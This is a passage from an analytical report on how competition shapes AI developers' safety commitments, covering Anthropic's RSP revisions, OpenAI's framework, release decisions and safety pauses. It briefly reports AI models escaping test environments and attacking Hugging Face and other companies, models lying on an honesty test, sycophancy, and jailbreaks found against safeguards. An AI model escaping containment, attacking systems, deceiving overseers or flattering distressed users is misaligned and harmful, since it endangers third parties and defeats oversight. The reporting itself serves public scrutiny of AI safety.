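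As written, the copies resembled the original quite closely. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical risk in four areas. It would release a model only if the rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing one only if the rating was high or lower. DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute. In Seoul, the signatories even accepted a version of the pause, agreeing that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

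It is less clear what the copied policies committed rivals to, because each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. Anthropic's policy was no stricter on this point, since Anthropic also judged its own compliance. The refusal to treat rivals' behaviour as an excuse did not become an industry norm either. In February 2025 DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

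Safeguards have spread too, though there is less evidence of this. Anthropic reports that some other companies now use classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with biological weapons, much as Anthropic does. But Drake Thomas, who had reason to claim more as an Anthropic employee, described "somewhat limited substantive uptake at other companies" in an exchange included in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

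#### Who caused the spread

Anthropic was the first to adopt a responsible scaling policy, but the idea came from elsewhere. In its 2023 text, Anthropic credited a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, were developing, along with government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. The British government was already promoting the idea as "responsible capability scaling". In a statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's request and said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

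People also carried the idea between organisations. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and METR was in contact with several developers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR promote these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite of its RSP. Ideas can spread through a small professional community like this even if no company loses customers or recruits over them.

Amodei's explanation holds only if candidates chose Anthropic partly because of the RSP, and rivals wrote frameworks because they noticed this. There is some evidence of the first, since Thomas agreed that the RSP played "some role" in attracting staff who cared about safety, although he thought Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. The second is harder to establish because Amodei does not name the practices or the companies in his recruitment story.

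OpenAI's quick response is the best evidence that Anthropic's example mattered. The later, wider spread of such policies probably owes more to governments. They gave companies a public deadline, and several of the Seoul signatories, such as Samsung and the South Korean internet company Naver, had probably lost few researchers to Anthropic.

### The first changes

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, after a year of trying to follow it. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from that year. One round of tests was finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The new version allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three and removed the fixed buffer. Anthropic said that the short interval had made teams put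 frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and that nobody yet knew how to measure a buffer so precisely. This explanation is believable and has little to do with competition, but the changes also made the policy easier to comply with.

A more serious dispute followed in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including early-warning tests for it, before training an ASL-3 model. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that Anthropic had not done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did give capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these were high-level descriptions without the promised warning tests.

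Anthropic had in fact withdrawn the promise in March 2025, and its changelog now records the withdrawal. The company had decided that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining the next level in advance would add needless complexity. According to Obsolete, the main version history on Anthropic's website did not mention the change at the time, so readers had to open a linked document with the edits marked to find it.

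Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees was a minor part of the danger, because a would-be bioweapon maker was more likely to get help by tricking the public version of the model. The timing still looks bad, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it first had to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned something or needed to ship.

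The same release is also the best evidence that the RSP worked. Anthropic was not certain that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger. It says it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. The policy therefore led the company to adopt safeguards that cost money and sometimes get in customers' way.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

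Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Pause training or release if safeguards lag | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
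| Required safeguards for levels beyond current models | ASL-3 protections remain, and stricter measures become recommendations for the whole industry |
| Stronger security to come, able to stop most thefts by states | A recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | No such threshold; the next one is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |

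On 10 February, Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the entry-level researcher threshold, but that it was finding this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. Two weeks later, the last of these changes removed the threshold. By then Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered part of what the written case would have contained.

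In exchange, Anthropic took on several new duties. It must maintain a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and report whether it meets them. One goal is to centralise records of all its important AI development work and use AI to search them for threats and misconduct. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", and it can revise them.

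Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must estimate the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a company can run a dangerous system for months before customers see it. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must compare itself with those rivals in the report, describe what it did to push for regulation, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

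Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials.

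Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, stated that Anthropic might pause even where the policy did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which makes the review less dependent on management. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace the few hundred world-leading specialists from whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

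Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, required the company to disclose every redaction in its public reports. But it guaranteed access to a fully unredacted report to only 200 or more employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. It also clarified the "highly capable" threshold, which determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises about competitors apply. If AI tools sped up research a great deal while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed on the basis of pace. A model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost would still cross it.

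### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy included a provision about competitors well before 2026. Under a clause in the October 2024 version, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI models, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

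On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the clause and OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether its models could spread disinformation.

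OpenAI's clause was in some ways stricter than the one Anthropic had at the time. It applied only after a rival had released a system, while Anthropic could act on a prediction. It also limited how far OpenAI could loosen its standards. However, each company would decide for itself whether it had met its conditions.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If one developer releases a dangerous model while three others hold theirs back, each of the three can argue, perhaps correctly, that releasing its own would add little to the existing danger. If all three act on that argument, four dangerous models will be on the market instead of one. The most careless company would then have set the standard for everyone, as the most reckless player does in Polborn's 2025 model.

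In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its clause with an appendix of three promises:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
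| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for the same effort or less | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, so Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation. Most race models predict that the pressure to cut corners is greatest there. The first promise in the appendix stops applying at about the point where the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues drops its precautions.

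Conditional promises make sense in the middle range of the worked example, where each firm does best by matching its rival. But they work only if companies can see how careful the others are, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The second promise requires good evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one secretive company is enough to suspend it.

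Williams and Freund like the third promise, which they see as supporting a race to the top, and hope other companies will copy it. The promise could help an improvement spread, but one company still has to make that improvement first.

The two GovAI researchers also say that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Now it begins with weaker ones and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The two rules would lead to similar behaviour if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, the new rule favours going ahead rather than the caution favoured by the old one.

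### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main argument is the collective action problem from the first section. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a TIME interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

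This is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure because it comes from both the policy itself and a senior executive. But no particular launch by a rival prompted the change. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it. It gave up a future safeguard because of what it expected competitors to do, which is how a race to the bottom begins. It did not cut its existing safeguards, so competition had not yet lowered the standard in practice.

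Competition only partly explains the loosening. Anthropic had also found that its thresholds were far vaguer than it had hoped. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. This ambiguity undermined the hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Governments had also become more interested in AI competitiveness than in safety.

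Some of the later safeguards may also have been impossible. Anthropic cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which says that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company with no rivals would have faced the same problem, but it could have waited for a solution, which Anthropic believed it could not do.

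As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to convince itself that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The more a company would lose by pausing in a competitive market, the stronger this incentive becomes. Tying large penalties to a company's own risk assessments can therefore make those assessments less honest. This is a reason to separate the two, and also a reason to have someone outside the company do the assessments.

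### The charge of broken promises

Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of the policy, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus's crew bound him so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. He also said that Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right about the last point, the RSP may have helped delay the laws that Anthropic now says it needs.

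Mowshowitz collects several answers from Anthropic employees. Evan Hubinger, who in 2023 had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", said he had meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. Thomas conceded the most, writing that he and other employees had shown poor judgement in presenting the commitments as more ironclad than they were. But he denied that the early policy had set back regulation, and maintained that Anthropic follows its current policy.

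Hubinger's defence is technically right, since the 2023 policy did describe how Anthropic could amend it. But a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive gives rivals little reason to hold back in return.

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought the company should face consequences for breaking its word. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but argued that the word "commitment" no longer fits its new statements and that "intending" would be more accurate.

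Williams and Freund were critical of the new policy at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. A company that kept the old wording would probably have ended up arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Still, they point out that Anthropic largely judges its own performance, and that it could have made other promises without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be doing more to bring it about.

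The critics' broader claim, that a promise dropped under pressure was never a standard, is right about the pause but too strong about the rest of the policy. Nobody ever saw Anthropic stop training a model because of the RSP, so the pause was only a prediction about how the company would behave. Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards, used them when it was unsure that it had to, and kept them when it rewrote the policy. They were ambitious, but a single company could put them in place without losing its competitive position.

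Williams and Freund also worried that other developers, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might now weaken them without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Three months later, OpenAI had not abandoned its framework. In a separate May 2026 document on how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

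## Release decisions, from shortened tests to a withheld model

Competition should put the most pressure on safety work just before a release. By then a developer has spent most of the money, and the model earns little until customers can use it. Reporters and watchdogs have documented several rushed releases since 2024, though two developers held back in 2026.

### Less time to test

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with its next models, compared with several months in earlier years. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating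 them.

The second report does connect the cut to rivals, but its sources were anonymous, and both explanations could be true at once.

Safety documents have also arrived late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published the model card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Google called the first release experimental, but the public could already use it.

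Testing time is an imperfect measure of care, because a company can test at length and then launch regardless of the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a coding model that February, reports 3,526 hours of test attacks on a safeguard that screens for dangerous hacking help. Testers spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a safeguard on many different requests. They found six that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found another in about ten hours, although it needed many retries.

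OpenAI promised to fix the six complete jailbreaks but decided that they should not block the launch, because the model had other layers of protection. This may have been a sound decision, but the company did not say what result would have stopped the launch, so outsiders can learn little from the number of hours.

### The Midas Project's record

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Its best-known allegation also concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group says that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

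OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but said it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes. OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework describes.

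Critics did not accept the explanation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). An earlier forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had mentioned in passing that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. This suggests that, before the launch, at least one careful reader understood the rule roughly as the Midas Project did. OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended, but the company explained it only in the document that accompanied the launch.

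Nolan describes the model as part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding, which gives the company a motive to hurry. But no document or insider has shown that it skipped the safeguards because of competition. California's attorney general, who can enforce a company's published framework under state law, would not say whether there was an investigation.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes two further cases:

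- On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but a spokesperson said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the launch it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, so users may have had a new model for seven days without one.
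- In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to xAI, the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

xAI's rule was more precise than most, which is why outsiders could see the company break it. A precise limit also gives a company a number to aim just below. A model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time.

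Gallagher concludes that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with shipping a model. The cases support the claim that this can happen, but they cannot show how often, because a watchdog looking for violations has little reason to record launches where a company kept its word. The article's best evidence about motive comes from Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who confirmed that the old RSP had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

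### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a broader comparison. Its summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, using an absolute standard and choosing how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

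The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives scores from a year earlier for seven of the nine companies. On this scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
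| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

Over the year, every company with two scores improved except xAI. But since the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai have dropped a grade or more, and only Meta has gone up. The winter comparison is probably fairer, because 35 of the 37 indicators are the same. The two new indicators cover serious incidents and military use, and may explain part of the decline.

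The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came near a danger threshold. They warned that making such promises conditional on competitors' behaviour encourages a race to the bottom. A company can still score better by publishing more about its tests, even while promising less about what it will do with the results.

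An index based mostly on public evidence rewards disclosure. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The graders also have a point of view. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent reviewers share its worries. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own safety controls. This is a fair point about its business, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

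The index is meant to start a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that competitive pressure may reward profits over safety, and that it wants to counter this by making companies' practices comparable and putting pressure on their reputations. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now take part. But pressure on reputation works best on companies that want to be known for safety, and xAI, whose score fell furthest, did not return the survey this time, although it had for earlier editions.

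### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and turning them into attacks. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first.

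Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the withheld model through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The launch partners also included Google, so Anthropic was sharing its best model with a direct competitor. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

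#### Whether the danger was real

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the product. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not test the model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. The research group combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

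Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit a known flaw. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but those organisations were also looking much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview on code that other AI tools had already checked. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

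The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. According to Quinn, the institute's researchers could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic therefore had a real reason to be cautious, although it did not know how much damage a public release would have done.

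#### What the delay cost

Anthropic promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). Its expense was probably smaller, since credits are valued at the selling price rather than the cost of running the model. It is harder to estimate the sales Anthropic lost during the nine weeks when ordinary customers could not buy its best model.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A partner, which Gold (2026) identified as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, found a way around the safeguards and told the government. The Commerce Department then banned all use by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic called the workarounds "simple" and said other public models had similar ones. It had to switch off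 both Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, and the government lifted the ban on 30 June, as Gokkoyun (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

As a result, Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model to the general public for only about three days in the second quarter. Its revenue for that quarter still exceeded $11.5 billion, while OpenAI's was $6.7 billion. Holding back its best model evidently did not ruin Anthropic's business, perhaps because its older models were good enough for most work. A company further behind might have lost more. These figures also do not show that customers rewarded Anthropic for its restraint, since they may have just liked its other products.

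#### Whether rivals followed

Mythos Preview appears to have been roughly four months ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling by the time of Epoch AI's review. This estimate comes from comparing the two models' positions relative to the trend, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Some people thought GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview. They had some grounds, because testers had run certain benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing participants received a much stronger version.

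In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners the government had approved. So within three months of Anthropic's announcement, officials considered a competitor's model powerful enough for similar treatment.

OpenAI accepted a restricted release, but this is weak evidence that it copied Anthropic. The government had asked for the restriction, and OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI had also begun to limit access before Glasswing existed. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which started with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, required frequent users of the riskiest functions to prove their identity. This restriction was much looser, since anyone who logged in could use those functions at first.

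Anthropic kept its own restriction in place, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that access to the later Mythos 5.1 also remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations. The company had found a way to sell most of a model's abilities while withholding the most dangerous version, which is easier to sustain than refusing to sell anything.

### OpenAI's August pause

In August 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms this, but shows that the company took several separate steps:

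- It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, with no restart date, while it did smaller tests.
- On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Many Astra projects stayed suspended until staff could move them to more secure systems, though some continued.

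Another cause was an attack in mid-July, when an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but its own post lists both the attack and the risk rating as reasons for urgency. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

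It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In late July, two weeks before the company's finding, experts were already telling Fortune (2026) that its models might have crossed the Critical threshold. Some work on Astra also continued after the finding, under the strictest security. OpenAI can argue that it complied, because the framework required it to specify the safeguards, not to finish installing them. The company did at least accept an expensive conclusion about its own model. It also did not use its 2025 clause on rivals' releases, which Fortune reported at the time could extend even to models with critical risk.

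The pause came at an awkward time commercially. Liu (2026), in the Chinese article *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% from the previous quarter, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was well ahead. New monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. The timing suggests that OpenAI cared about more than catching up.

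Liu also quotes commenters who thought a "safety pause" could become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a real safety pause from an excuse. In this case, the attack on Hugging Face was real, and OpenAI described its new controls in some detail. But Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones, so the company gave up research time rather than an imminent launch.

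ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Altman also said the industry should coordinate on shared safety standards, although OpenAI had acted alone. By then, more than 1,000 tech employees had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). In September another model escaped, and OpenAI paused training again.

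### Which faults customers notice

If Rinehart is right that pressure to release new models also drives developers to build alignment tools, competition can improve models' behaviour without such pauses. He quotes Jan Leike, by then Anthropic's head of alignment, as saying that automated audits had given researchers the first alignment score they could try to improve. Once a fault can be scored, engineers can work on it as they would on speed or accuracy.

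Rinehart borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that people usually discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Wildavsky favoured resilience (absorbing a shock and recovering) over anticipation (preventing harm before it happens) because each correction adds to what people know. A developer that stopped building models would also stop learning how to control them. Rinehart accepts that this approach may fail if capabilities grow faster than developers can correct their mistakes, and that the trend of 2025 might not continue in much stronger models.

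GPT-5.3-Codex offers a good example of the kind of fault his argument explains. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across changes a user had made. During training, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also created a test to check whether this had worked. A programmer who loses a day's work will complain or switch to a competitor, so OpenAI would have had reason to fix this fault even if it cared only about sales.

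But customers do not always want more caution. OpenAI first launched the online version of Codex with no internet access, to reduce the risk of malicious instructions and leaked passwords. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. OpenAI then let them turn on internet access, but kept it off by default.

Safeguards against hackers also inconvenience honest customers. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37% of the user requests and 24% of the model answers that OpenAI's monitor flagged were actually risky. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous cases. A rival could win over frustrated security professionals with a more permissive filter, and hackers might then use its model to attack people who were never customers of either company.

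Some harmful behaviour pleases customers at first. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute linked sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with and flattering its user, to cases of psychosis and suicide. A chatbot that always agrees may be more popular than one that tells a distressed person they are mistaken. Market pressure could therefore make sycophancy worse until lawsuits or public anger made it expensive.

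Buyers who compare finished products cannot see some faults, because they occur inside the developer. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had intentionally switched off some safeguards for a test. Anthropic's models were also running without their public safeguards when they broke into three companies' systems. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, who said that models used inside the labs have not necessarily been through much safety testing. The AI Safety Index similarly found that OpenAI had finished some external tests only after a period of broad internal use.

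After the July attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. That fits Wildavsky's idea of learning from mistakes. But the lesson came from an attack on another company, and customers' preferences played little part. The lesson also depended on the mistake being small enough to recover from.

### How much competition explains

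The best available evidence about how far competition shaped these decisions comes from imperfect comparisons.

Anthropic and xAI compete in the same market but have very different scores on the AI Safety Index. Competition alone cannot explain that gap, and the priorities of owners and managers probably matter a great deal. Competition could still be lowering every company's standards.

OpenAI faced strong competitors in both February and August of 2026 but acted differently each time. In February it read its own framework narrowly and launched GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it held back, even though it was further behind commercially. Between the two decisions, its models had attacked another company, and Astra had received a higher risk rating. This suggests that a visible accident can outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a while, though too much changed to isolate one cause.

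Competition probably had less effect on whether Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview than on how long the restriction could be useful. A company with no rivals could have waited until defenders had fixed most of the flaws. Anthropic expected others to build similar models soon, which gave it a reason to start the repairs quickly but also limited how long withholding its own model could help. If its lead was about four months, further delay would have protected the public less and less, unless OpenAI and the others held back too.

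## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused. Customers who dislike a safeguard can usually only complain or leave, but the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours later, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The case tests what happens to a safety standard when a large buyer wants fewer restrictions than the seller offers.

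### The demand and the refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background, most of which neither side disputes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

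Anthropic set looser rules for the military than for commercial customers. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and the company could not see how the department used its model. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's limits.

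In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

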